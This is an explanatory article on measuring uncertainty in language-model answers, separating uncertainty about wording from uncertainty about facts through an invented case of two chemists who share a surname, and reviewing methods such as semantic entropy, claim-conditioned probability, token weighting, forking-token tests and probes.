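# Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about facts in language-model answers, with the case of two people who share a surname

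## Two kinds of uncertainty and a third case that looks like neither

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text one small piece at a time, assigning a probability to each candidate for the next piece. Uncertainty quantification is the field that tries to use those probabilities, or the differences between repeated answers to the same question, to warn that an answer may be false. This is difficult because a model can spread its probability over several wordings of one fact as easily as over several claims that cannot all be true. Only the uncertainty between conflicting claims matters to someone deciding whether to believe the answer.

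In this invented example, Ilse and Konrad Tarnowick are chemists who share a surname. Ilse is alive and still working, while Konrad died in 2016. When asked what happened to Ilse, a language model answers "She died in 2016" with probability 0.45, "She passed away in 2016" with 0.35, "She has been dead since 2016" with 0.16, and "She is still working" with 0.04. A claim here is one statement, true or false, about a person whose identity is beyond doubt. The first three answers make the same claim. The fourth contradicts it and is true.

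Phrasing uncertainty is probability divided among different wordings of the same claim, such as "died", "passed away" and "has been dead". Knowledge uncertainty is probability divided among incompatible claims, such as that Ilse is dead and that she is working, because the model lacks the fact or cannot settle it. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, call these "lexical and syntactic" and "semantic" uncertainty. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, call it surface form uncertainty when a model might write "art" or "painting", and claim uncertainty when it might give painting, acting or sculpture as somebody's field of study. They argue that only claim uncertainty matters for fact-checking. They also identify uncertainty about which claim to make next, which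 fits neither category. A biography can go on to the year of graduation or the field of study and be equally factual either way. A direct question like the one about Ilse mostly removes this uncertainty because it fixes what the answer has to be about.

### Tokens, sampling and entropy

Language models process text in units called tokens. OpenAI says a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and is about four characters long in English. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next item. When the items are tokens, these probabilities form the next-token distribution.

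All four answers about Ilse begin with "She". The next word is "died", "passed", "has" or "is". For simplicity, suppose that each of these words is one token and that it fully determines the rest of the sentence. The next-token probabilities after "She" are then 0.45, 0.35, 0.16 and 0.04, the same as the probabilities of the complete answers. In general, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

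Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, which is why the same question can bring back different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. The model first computes a score s(w) for each token w. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the conversion from scores to probabilities at temperature T:

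P(w) = e^(s(w)/T) / Σ e^(s(w′)/T)

At T = 1 the model's own distribution comes out unchanged. Lower values push probability towards the front-runner and higher values flatten the list.

*Certain but not Probable* (2025) notes that some vendors, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, give users the natural logarithm of each token's probability. A probability of 0.45 is returned as about −0.80, and e^(−0.80) converts it back. The vendors supply these figures only along the sequence the model chose, so an entropy computed from them is probably slightly too low.

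Entropy condenses a distribution into one number. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948):

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely alternatives have 2 bits, the most that four alternatives can have. The entropy is 0 only when one alternative has all the probability.

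### One distribution, two entropies

Applied to the four sentences about Ilse, the formula gives this:

| Answer | p | −log₂ p | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| She died in 2016 | 0.45 | 1.152 | 0.518 |
| She passed away in 2016 | 0.35 | 1.515 | 0.530 |
| She has been dead since 2016 | 0.16 | 2.644 | 0.423 |
| She is still working | 0.04 | 4.644 | 0.186 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.657 |

So the entropy over wordings is 1.657 bits, not far below the ceiling of 2. Now add up the probabilities of the sentences that make the same claim. The death gets 0.45 + 0.35 + 0.16 = 0.96, and "still working" keeps its 0.04. The entropy over these two meanings is

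0.96 × 0.0589 + 0.04 × 4.6439 = 0.0565 + 0.1858 = 0.242 bits.

The missing 1.415 bits should be the choice of words, and a direct calculation confirms it. Given that the answer reports a death, the three wordings have shares of 0.45/0.96 = 0.469, 0.35/0.96 = 0.365 and 0.16/0.96 = 0.167. Their entropy is 0.512 + 0.531 + 0.431 = 1.474 bits. That choice arises in 96 per cent of the answers. In the other 4 per cent there is only one wording and nothing to choose. The average is 0.96 × 1.474 + 0.04 × 0 = 1.415 bits. Hence

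H(wording) = H(meaning) + H(wording given meaning)

1.657 = 0.242 + 1.415

(To two decimals the figures are 1.66, 0.24 and 1.41, and rounding makes them miss by a hundredth.)

Shannon proved the general form of this identity. The uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about one of them plus the average uncertainty that remains about the other once the first is known. Here the two things are meaning and wording. Each sentence has exactly one meaning, so the pair contains no more uncertainty than the sentence alone, and the joint entropy is H(wording). This step would fail for a sentence such as "Tarnowick died in 2016", which could be about either chemist, so a claim must leave no doubt about which person it describes. Shannon had built a version of the rule into his definition of entropy. He required a measure that varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with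 the number of equally likely alternatives, and gives the same total when one choice is split into two successive ones. He showed that only formulas of the form −Σ p log p, up to the choice of unit, meet all three requirements.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give a smaller example of the same kind in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits over wordings and 0.47 bits over meanings, converted from the paper's natural logarithms. If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris" and the probabilities stay the same, both entropies are 1.36 bits.

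The effect also occurs in real models. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction includes refineries, mills and manufacturing plants. The sampled answers differed in phrasing, but all named the industrial sector. Entropy over wordings flagged the answer as a probable fabrication, while entropy over meanings did not. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, raise the same objection to scores computed directly from token probabilities, which can make a model that is entirely certain of the correct fact look highly uncertain merely because it has many ways to state it.

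The wording term also depends on the phrasing of the question. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical illustration in which a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", two names for the same patient state. A reworded prompt with the same information produces 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but the total probability of their shared meaning is still 0.60.

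### When the spread is about the fact

A question about the year Ilse was born leaves little uncertainty about wording, because the answer needs only four digits. Suppose the model answers 1958 with probability 0.30, 1961 with 0.25, 1963 with 0.25 and 1966 with 0.20. The entropy is 0.521 + 0.500 + 0.500 + 0.464 = 1.985 bits. Each year excludes the others, so every answer has a different meaning, the wording term is zero, and all 1.985 bits are uncertainty about the fact.

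A check that computes one entropy over the raw answers would therefore treat the two questions much alike, returning 1.66 bits for the death and 1.99 for the birth year. But differences in wording account for about 85 per cent of the entropy for the death and none of the entropy for the birth year. Whichever birth year is correct, the model gives a wrong one in at least 70 per cent of its answers.

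Sampling at a low temperature can hide this uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1 to measure entropy and at 0.1 to get a model's best answer. If the year is a single token, the answer 1958 would make up about 75 per cent of the samples at 0.1, and the entropy would fall to 1.13 bits. The model would have no more information about Ilse than before, so two entropies are comparable only at the same temperature.

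Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) document a case of uncertainty about facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond with the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". The real date is in autumn. The required format left almost no room for differences in wording, and the three dates contradict one another.

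Three draws are too few to measure the entropy. Giving each date a probability of one third yields 1.58 bits, whereas a model that guessed evenly over 365 days would have 8.51. But three draws are enough to make it very unlikely that the model had settled on one date. If a single date had held 0.96 of the probability, as the death does in Ilse's case, three independent draws would all differ less than once in 200 tries.

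Models are prone to this sort of guessing about birthdays because a person's birthday can't be worked out from anything else about them. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the error rate. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

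### The confident error

The entropy over the meanings of the answers about Ilse is low, at 0.24 bits, but the model's claim that she died in 2016 is false. This is a confident error, a false claim to which the model assigns nearly all its probability. Splitting the entropy into two terms does not reveal such an error.

The reason is that the formula takes only probabilities as input. If someone asks the model about Konrad and it gives the same four answers with the same probabilities, but with "he" in place of "she", the entropies are again 1.66 bits over wordings and 0.24 bits over meanings, though this time the answer is true. If we instead swap the two totals for Ilse, so that the model puts 0.96 on "still working" and 0.04 on the death, the model is nearly always right about her, and the entropy over meanings is still 0.24 bits. This entropy measures how concentrated the model's probability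 is on one claim, regardless of which claim it is.

Somebody who looked only at the entropy over wordings might become suspicious at 1.66 bits, look Ilse up and find the mistake, but only by luck. The suspicion would come mostly from the choice between "died" and "passed away", and the true answer about Konrad would arouse just as much.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, stating that their method does not help where a model is systematically wrong. It targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change from one random draw to the next. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) has a section headed "Entropy is not Factuality", though it adds that the two are often related, which is the reason for measuring entropy at all. The 0.96 is the share of the model's probability that falls on sentences reporting Ilse's death, not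 the chance that she is dead. In Dixon's clinical illustration, the 0.60 on urgent wording corresponds to a probability of 0.51 that the patient's state is urgent. Converting one to the other requires comparison with cases for which an independent reference probability is available.

Confident errors also make uncertainty scores do worse in tests. These tests usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has 0.5. The false report of Ilse's death, with an entropy of 0.24 bits over its meanings, would rank as less uncertain than any correct answer with slightly higher entropy. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.691 for entropy over wordings and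 0.790 for entropy over meanings. Their test counted every kind of wrong answer, including consistent errors that a model had learned from its training data. Hoche and colleagues, who improved the step that decides whether two answers agree, report a mean of 0.76 on a different set of tests, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method they tried. A score with an AUROC of 0.76 still misorders about one in four pairs of right and wrong answers.

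## Finding which words in an answer carry the claim

A person checking an answer often has only that answer and, with some models, the probability of each token in it. The probabilities show where the model could easily have written something else. Finding out whether the alternative would have changed the claim takes a further test.

### Reading the answer position by position

Suppose the model's answer about Ilse is "She passed away in 2016". If each word is again one token, the verb again settles the rest of the sentence, and the full stop is left out, the answer looks like this:

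| Token | Probability | −log₂ p | Entropy at this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| passed | 0.35 | 1.515 | 1.657 |
| away | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column measures the spread over all the words the model might have put there. The column before it measures how improbable the chosen word was. Uncertainty scores use either measure, and sometimes both.

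All the entropy is at the verb, and the year has none. But each probability depends on the words before it, so the entropy of 0 at "2016" means only that the model always continues "She passed away in" with that year. It is not evidence that the year is right or that she died. Real models seldom reach exactly 0, but late words in an answer often come close. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes that the current year is 2021 and then names Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state. The model is almost certain to write her name once it has written the wrong year, so we have to look for the uncertainty earlier in the answer.

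The maximum or the average of the column of entropies gives a simple overall score. For Ilse's death the maximum is 1.66 bits and the average is 1.66/5 = 0.33. For "She was born in 1958", with the four competing years from the earlier example, the maximum is 1.99 and the average 0.40. A threshold low enough to flag the birth year with some margin will probably flag the death too. The death does need checking, but its score comes mainly from uncertainty about wording.

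These scores can also rate a true answer as more uncertain than a false one. "She is still working" is true and has the same 1.66 bits of entropy at the verb as the false answer, but it is one word shorter, so its average entropy is higher, at 0.41 bits. The gap is wider if we average −log₂ p instead. The true answer then gets 1.16 bits and the false one 0.30, because the model rarely produces "is".

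### The branching test

To find out what an uncertain word contributes, a checker can make the model write the alternatives and see where they lead.

1. Find the positions where some other token had a substantial probability. The answer about Ilse has one, after "She".
2. Keep the text before that position and replace the chosen word with one of the alternatives.
3. Let the model finish the answer from there, several times if the endings vary.
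4. Write out the claim that each ending makes, including whom it is about, and compare it with the original claim.
5. Do the same for the other alternatives, and note the probability of each.

After "She died", the model continues "in 2016", and after "She has", it continues "been dead since 2016", which makes the same claim. After "She is", it continues "still working", which contradicts that claim. The branches that keep the claim have a total probability of 0.96 and the branch that changes it has 0.04, so the choice of verb is nearly all phrasing uncertainty, with a little knowledge uncertainty. After "She was born in", however, every alternative year changes the claim.

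The result depends on how small a probability still counts as substantial. A checker who ignored everything below 5 per cent would never try "is", the true branch in this example, and would conclude that all branches include the death. Trying "is" wouldn't show that it is true, since the test only compares claims with one another, but it would give the checker a good reason to look Ilse up. If the model had put almost all its probability on the death, there would be no other branch to try.

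### Forks in real answers

Bigelow and colleagues ran a large version of this test on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They gave it questions from seven tasks, most of which asked it to reason step by step before answering. For each question, they took one answer as a base. At every position in that answer, they tried up to ten tokens, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and had the model complete the text 30 times from each token. They then used Google's Gemini Flash to extract the final answer from every completion.

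Each position has a distribution over final answers, weighted by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them. The distribution barely changes at a position that hardly matters, and they call a token where it shifts abruptly a forking token. To find these shifts, they used a statistical model that compares having no break in the series of distributions with having one or more. They counted a question as having a fork only when the evidence for a break was strong.

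Forks were common in some tasks and absent from others. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one in 63 per cent of the questions that asked the model to join the last letters of four names. The figure was 43 per cent for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 32 per cent for HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts in sequence. It was 7 per cent for short stories with two permitted endings and zero for puzzles about coin flips.

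One of the HotpotQA questions concerned an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first part of the text, the most probable final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia Sara", and almost all the probability shifted to her. Mia Sara was also born on 19 June, but in 1967. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40 per cent at the first token and close to 100 per cent at the last, so looking only at the end of the answer would have given no sign of the better alternative.

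In that case the fork is at the name, where a reader would expect it. A physics question also forked at an expected place, the first digit of the numerical answer, where 9 had a probability of 54 per cent and 8 had 29 per cent. But other forks were at words that seem unrelated to the claim. In an arithmetic problem about electricity use, the model had written "weekly consumption" and could continue with an opening parenthesis or with "by". The most probable final answer was $3,528 after the parenthesis and $504 after "by", and both were wrong. The correct answer, 21, had been the most probable at the start but no longer was by this point.

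An opening parenthesis doesn't state a claim, but here it largely determines which claim the model will make several words later. A test that branches only at names and dates would miss forks like this, which is a good reason to run it on punctuation and small words too.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model writes a whole answer without drawing a token that markedly changes the outcome. The average ranged from 0.13 for MMLU to 0.33 for AQuA, a set of mathematical word problems. It was only 0.20 for the coin-flip puzzles, even though the search for abrupt shifts had found no forks in them. That search follows the text the model actually wrote, while the second estimate also counts tokens it could have drawn instead. The distribution can therefore stay steady along the written answer even when some nearby answers disagree with it.

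These figures come from one model, now old, and from about 30 questions for most tasks. The experiment also used about a million tokens, or $2, for each answer. A five-word reply with one uncertain position needs far less, since 30 completions for each of the four words after "She" would be 120 short sentences. For a page of text, the cost is a reason to look for a cheaper method.

### Weighting words by relevance

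One approach that takes less computation keeps the original answer and gives more weight to the words that matter most to its meaning. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proposed such a method, SAR, in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*. Their example is the answer "density of an object" to a question about the ratio of mass to volume. Nearly all the meaning is in "density", yet the word "of" can account for most of the measured uncertainty. In answers from OPT-13b, an open model from Meta, they found that most tokens had little relevance and that these tokens together contributed more of the uncertainty than the relevant ones.

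SAR measures a token's relevance by deleting it and using a separate language model to score, from 0 to 1, how similar the shortened text is to the original. The relevance is 1 minus that score. SAR then scales the relevances in an answer so that they add up to 1, multiplies each by its token's −log p, and sums the products.

Token weights alone raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.675 to 0.678, across four chat models and two sets of questions. A different part of the method, which lowers the uncertainty of an answer when other sampled answers resemble it, reached 0.727 without token weights. Combining the two gave 0.724.

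The weighting is based on the assumption that uncertainty about an important word reflects uncertainty about something important. This can fail, as it does in Ilse's case. "Passed" is an important word, because "She away in 2016" hardly means anything. Suppose the five words have relevances of 0.05, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.35 (these figures are invented too). The weighted score is then 0.40 × 1.515 = 0.61 bits, twice the plain average of 0.30. The high weight on "passed" is correct, but it amplifies an uncertainty that is mostly about style.

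Deletion can also miss words that matter. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) found in *HalluEntity* that SAR gave low scores to the parts of "Santa Cruz", since deleting either word leaves a sentence much like the original. First names might well get low scores for the same reason. Deleting "Ilse" from "Ilse Tarnowick passed away in 2016" leaves a very similar sentence, although only the first name distinguishes her from Konrad.

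### How well token scores find false details

Yeh and colleagues built HalluEntity to measure whether such scores pick out the false parts of a text. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which an earlier project, FActScore, had split into short statements, each labelled for truth. Yeh and colleagues gave GPT-4o two hand-annotated examples and had it match the statements to the words they came from, then checked and corrected the labels themselves. In a sentence about the actor Lanny Flaherty, "American" is labelled correct and "December 18, 1949" is labelled false.

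The labelled units are called entities, but they include far more than names, such as "strategic thinking" and many ordinary function words. The 157 biographies contain 18,785 entities, averaging 1.63 words each, and 15 per cent of the entities are false.

They then ran 17 open models over the biographies and calculated each entity's uncertainty as the average over its tokens. The models came from nine families, including Meta's Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Google's Gemma 2. None of them had written the biographies, so the experiment measures how uncertain one model is about another model's words, which is harder than judging an answer from the probabilities that produced it.

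They tested five scores. Likelihood is −log p of the chosen token, and entropy is the spread at its position. Claim-conditioned probability, the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, compares alternatives that mean the same as the chosen token with alternatives that contradict it. SAR contributes its token weights. The fifth, Focus, scores only keywords, adjusts their probabilities for how common the words are in general, and passes uncertainty on from earlier words to later ones. The February 2025 version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, gives these results for Llama 3 8B:

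| Score | AUROC | Flagged entities that are false | False entities that are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

The last two columns use the threshold that best balanced false alarms against missed errors for each score. Because 15 per cent of all entities are false, flagging entities at random would be right 15 per cent of the time. Entropy's flags are right 17 per cent of the time. Claim-conditioned probability flags almost every entity at its best threshold. SAR raises fewer false alarms but misses about half the errors. Focus is clearly the best of the five, but about six in ten of its warnings are still wrong.

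Part of its lead is easy to get, because ignoring words such as "is" and "to" removes many false alarms at once. It is much worse at telling correct names from incorrect ones. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, it marked "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" as suspicious, though both were correct. A model can be uncertain which name comes next simply because many names would fit.

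The position of the errors explains some of the failures. Only 9 per cent of the first six words in a sentence were false, against 36 per cent of the last six, but the models' uncertainty was high at the start and low towards the end. "She passed away in 2016" has the same pattern, with 1.66 bits at the second word and none at the year. Focus is designed to counter this. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, likelihood assigned little uncertainty to the false phrase "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005", and Focus raised it because of the earlier false phrase "Ukrainian club". For Ilse, Focus would presumably add some of the verb's uncertainty to the year. That would flag a false detail, but mostly because of the choice between "died" and "passed away".

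Larger models hardly helped. Within six of the families, choosing the bigger model typically gained less than 0.01, except in Gemma 2, where Focus gained 0.12 in AUROC. All five scores also did badly on biographies with few errors, where readers most need help finding the false detail.

Later work has improved on these results. *Enoki* (2026) tests systems that extract the facts from an answer and verify them explicitly. The best of them reached an AUROC of 0.797 on HalluEntity, close to the 0.78 of Focus and the 0.776 of GPT-5.2 when simply prompted to find the errors. The gap is wider on the area under the precision-recall curve, which concentrates on the false entities. There the best *Enoki* system scored 0.55, compared with 0.40 for Focus and 0.37 for GPT-5.2.

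### Comparison with a larger model

None of the scores so far shows whether a better-informed model would have been uncertain at the same place. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) based their method on this question in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. In their example, the text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, "Sweden", so a model that is uncertain there lacks knowledge. The shorter text "Vänern is" has many reasonable continuations, and no amount of training would remove the uncertainty.

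To label real text, they ran a small and a large model over the same passages, mostly new Wikipedia articles that neither had seen in training. They selected tokens where the small model was uncertain. If the large model was nearly certain there (an entropy of at most about 0.2 bits), they counted the small model's uncertainty as reducible. If the large model was about as uncertain, they treated the uncertainty as a property of the text.

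They then tested whether the small model's internal state already contains this information. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the small model's activations as input, to predict the label without access to the large model. With Llama models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, and on tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a threshold on the small model's entropy. Probes trained only on Wikipedia still scored 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums.

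These results are for an easier problem than a checker would face. The test sets had equal numbers of both kinds of token and left out tokens on which the large model was neither nearly certain nor as uncertain as the small one. When Ahdritz and colleagues included those tokens, accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to 75. On ordinary text, where the two kinds of token occur in very unequal numbers, they report few false alarms but many misses.

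They also tried a method that needs no large model. It gives the small model a possible next token as a hint, repeats the prompt, and measures whether the model copies the hint. The method assumes that the model will copy the hint if it lacks a fact, but not if there are many good continuations. AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.71 on Llama models, but close to chance on Pythia, another family of open models.

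A more basic problem is that the labels record whether the large model is confident, and it may be confidently wrong. If the large model is also uncertain between "died" and "passed" for the verb in Ilse's answer, the method attributes the uncertainty to the text, which is mostly right. If the large model nearly always writes "is still working", the method correctly marks a gap in the small model's knowledge. But the method marks the same gap if the large model nearly always writes "died", even though the large model makes the same factual error and only has a firmer preference about wording. The small model is already certain about the year, so the method has nothing to label there.

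The paired models within each family could plausibly share errors because they had the same training data. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the large models have gaps in their knowledge and that false information in training data can cause fabrications, though they expect most fabrications to have other causes. Labels based on facts would avoid the problem of shared errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also uses a probe to score each token, but compares the scores with labels for whether each entity is supported.

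### Getting the token probabilities

Most of these methods need token probabilities, which developers usually call logprobs. Whether a commercial model supplies them has depended on the model and the request settings. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request to GPT-4.1 nano for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which is enough to start the branching test.

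Logprobs have been harder to get from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the visible answer. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model since o1-preview had offered them. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message from the GPT-5 series, which states that reasoning models do not support logprobs. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post from January 2026, reports getting logprobs from both models with the reasoning effort set to "none", but an empty list when the answer had to be in a fixed data format. These users' reports partly conflict, and they cover only earlier models, not GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI now recommends for demanding reasoning and coding, or GPT-6.2 Sol, which it recommends for everyday coding.

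In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for logprobs sent through Google's OpenAI-compatible service. A reply confirmed that this service did not support them yet, though Google's native interface may differ. With any provider, it is safest to send a test request to the exact model and settings before building a check that relies on logprobs.

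Even when a reasoning model returns logprobs, they may cover only the visible answer. If the model settled on Ilse's death during its hidden steps, the visible words could all have probabilities close to 1, and the checker would never receive the text where the model could have chosen differently.

A checker who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often each word follows "She". With 100 answers, the estimate for "passed" would usually fall within about ten percentage points of the true 0.35. Rare words require more answers. A sample of ten would miss "is", which has a probability of 0.04, about two times in three, and it takes 74 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

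The branching test doesn't require probabilities, as long as the model will continue a text from the middle. The version of GPT-3.5 that Bigelow and colleagues used does this by design. If a chat model doesn't, the checker can ask it to complete a sentence beginning "She is", but that is a new prompt, and the opening may lead the model to answer as if Ilse is alive.

The remaining option is to run an open model over the finished answer, as Yeh and colleagues did with ChatGPT's biographies. This gives a probability for every token, but the probabilities are the open model's. Its training data may not mention either Tarnowick, in which case it would give the year a low probability even in a correct report of Konrad's death.

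## Adding up the probabilities of different wordings

The branching test groups the possible endings of an answer by the claim they make, and the probabilities in each group add up to the probability of that claim. The total for Ilse's death was 0.96, while the sentence "She passed away in 2016" had a probability of 0.35.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues built this addition into a score for single words, which they call claim-conditioned probability (CCP). For each word in an answer,

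CCP = (probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning) / (probability of the alternatives that keep or contradict it)

The word the model wrote counts as one of the alternatives that keep the meaning. To find the others, the method takes the ten most likely words at that position, substitutes each for the original word and cuts the text off after it. A natural language inference model, a small classifier that compares two texts, then classifies the new text as entailing the original, contradicting it or neutral. The method leaves neutral alternatives out of both sums because they would start a different claim.

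In the answer about Ilse, "died" and "has" keep the meaning of "passed", and "is" contradicts it:

(0.45 + 0.35 + 0.16) / (0.45 + 0.35 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.96

To score a whole claim, Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the CCPs of its words and subtract the product from 1. Every other word in "She passed away in 2016" has a probability of 1, so the claim has an uncertainty of 0.04. The uncertainty would also be 0.04 if the model had written "died". With plain token probabilities, it would be 0.65 for "passed away" and 0.55 for "died".

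CCP also separates the claim about her death from the claim about her birth year. "She was born in 1958" has an uncertainty of 0.70 by either calculation, since no other year means the same as 1958. Plain token probabilities give the claim about her death a similar uncertainty, 0.65, while CCP gives it 0.04. But that claim is false, and a checker who trusted low scores would accept it.

### Words that get their meaning later

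The calculation above gave "has" a meaning that comes only from the words after it. The classifier receives the text only up to the word being compared, so it has to compare "She has" with "She passed". It would probably label both "She has" and "She is" neutral. The calculation would then lose the one true alternative, leaving only "died" and "passed", and the CCP would be 0.80/0.80 = 1.

The problem is worse if "has" can lead to different claims. Suppose that the model continues "She has" with "been dead since 2016" three times in four and with "retired", which implies that she is alive, one time in four. The 0.16 on "has" then consists of 0.12 for the death and 0.04 against it. If the classifier gets "is" right, the result depends on what it does with "has":

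| Treatment of "has" | Calculation | CCP of "passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | 0.96/1.00 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0.80/0.84 | 0.95 |
| Contradicts it | 0.80/1.00 | 0.80 |
| Divided according to its continuations | 0.92/1.00 | 0.92 |

Only the last row is correct, and getting it requires the model to finish the sentence, as in the branching test. CCP adds little time because it skips that step. With a classifier of 350 million parameters, it added 8 per cent to the time needed to write and score 100 biographies, and with one of 22 million it added 3 per cent.

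As a second shortcut, Fadeeva and colleagues always give function words such as "is" and "has" a CCP of 1, which raised the AUROC by 0.03 in their tests. This rule can hide the model's uncertainty when it lies in a function word. Suppose someone asks about Konrad and the model, with the same probabilities as for Ilse, answers "He is still working". The answer is false, and "is" had a probability of only 0.04. But the rule treats "is" as certain, and the words after it really are certain, so the claim gets an uncertainty of 0.

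### The test on biographies

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the score on biographies of 100 people, whom GPT-4 had picked as the most famous since 1900. Each model wrote its own biographies and GPT-4 split them into short claims. FActScore, an automatic fact-checking tool, then looked the English claims up in Wikipedia. The AUROCs for English were:

| Model | CCP | Plain token probabilities | Highest token entropy | Asking the model whether the claim is true |
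|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Removing the choice of words raised the score for every model, typically by 0.04 to 0.07, but the result is still far from reliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per position. That may be part of the reason, but in a separate test, cutting the alternatives from ten to five lowered the score by only 0.02.

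In one example, a biography of Madonna credited her with 20 Grammy awards. CCP flagged the false number, while plain token probabilities flagged a correct claim.

The tool's labels are also imperfect, and agreed with human annotators on only 77 per cent of a sample of 100 claims by Vicuna. Against the human labels, CCP scored 0.78, compared with 0.69 for token entropy and 0.72 for the fact-checking tool itself. CCP uses only the model's probabilities, while the tool could consult Wikipedia. CCP did at least as well on this sample, but 100 claims are too few to rank the two with confidence. In Chinese, Arabic and Russian, again with human labels, CCP scored between 0.56 and 0.68.

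These results are better than the 0.57 that CCP got on HalluEntity, where the models scored ChatGPT's text instead of their own. Fadeeva and colleagues had argued against scoring another model's text because the scoring model might have written something else. The people in their own test were also very famous. A model has probably read much less about someone like Ilse, and the test doesn't show how CCP would do on her.

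### When split wording changes the answer

So far, the division of probability among wordings has only distorted a score. It can also make a model give the wrong answer. Suppose another model has better information about Ilse and assigns these probabilities (again invented):

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| She died in 2016 | 0.40 |
| She is still working | 0.25 |
| She still works | 0.20 |
| She remains active | 0.15 |

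This model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the claim that she is alive. But many systems use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and the most likely word after "She" is "died", so these systems would answer falsely. Sampling at temperature 1 would give a true answer six times in ten. At a temperature of 0.1, the false answer would appear about 99 per cent of the time.

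*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect in multiple-choice tests. In one example, the question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

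Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic cue such as "the answer is:", so that a rare phrase is not penalised for being rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On an easier set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent, probably because many correct answers there are stock phrases that should have a high probability.

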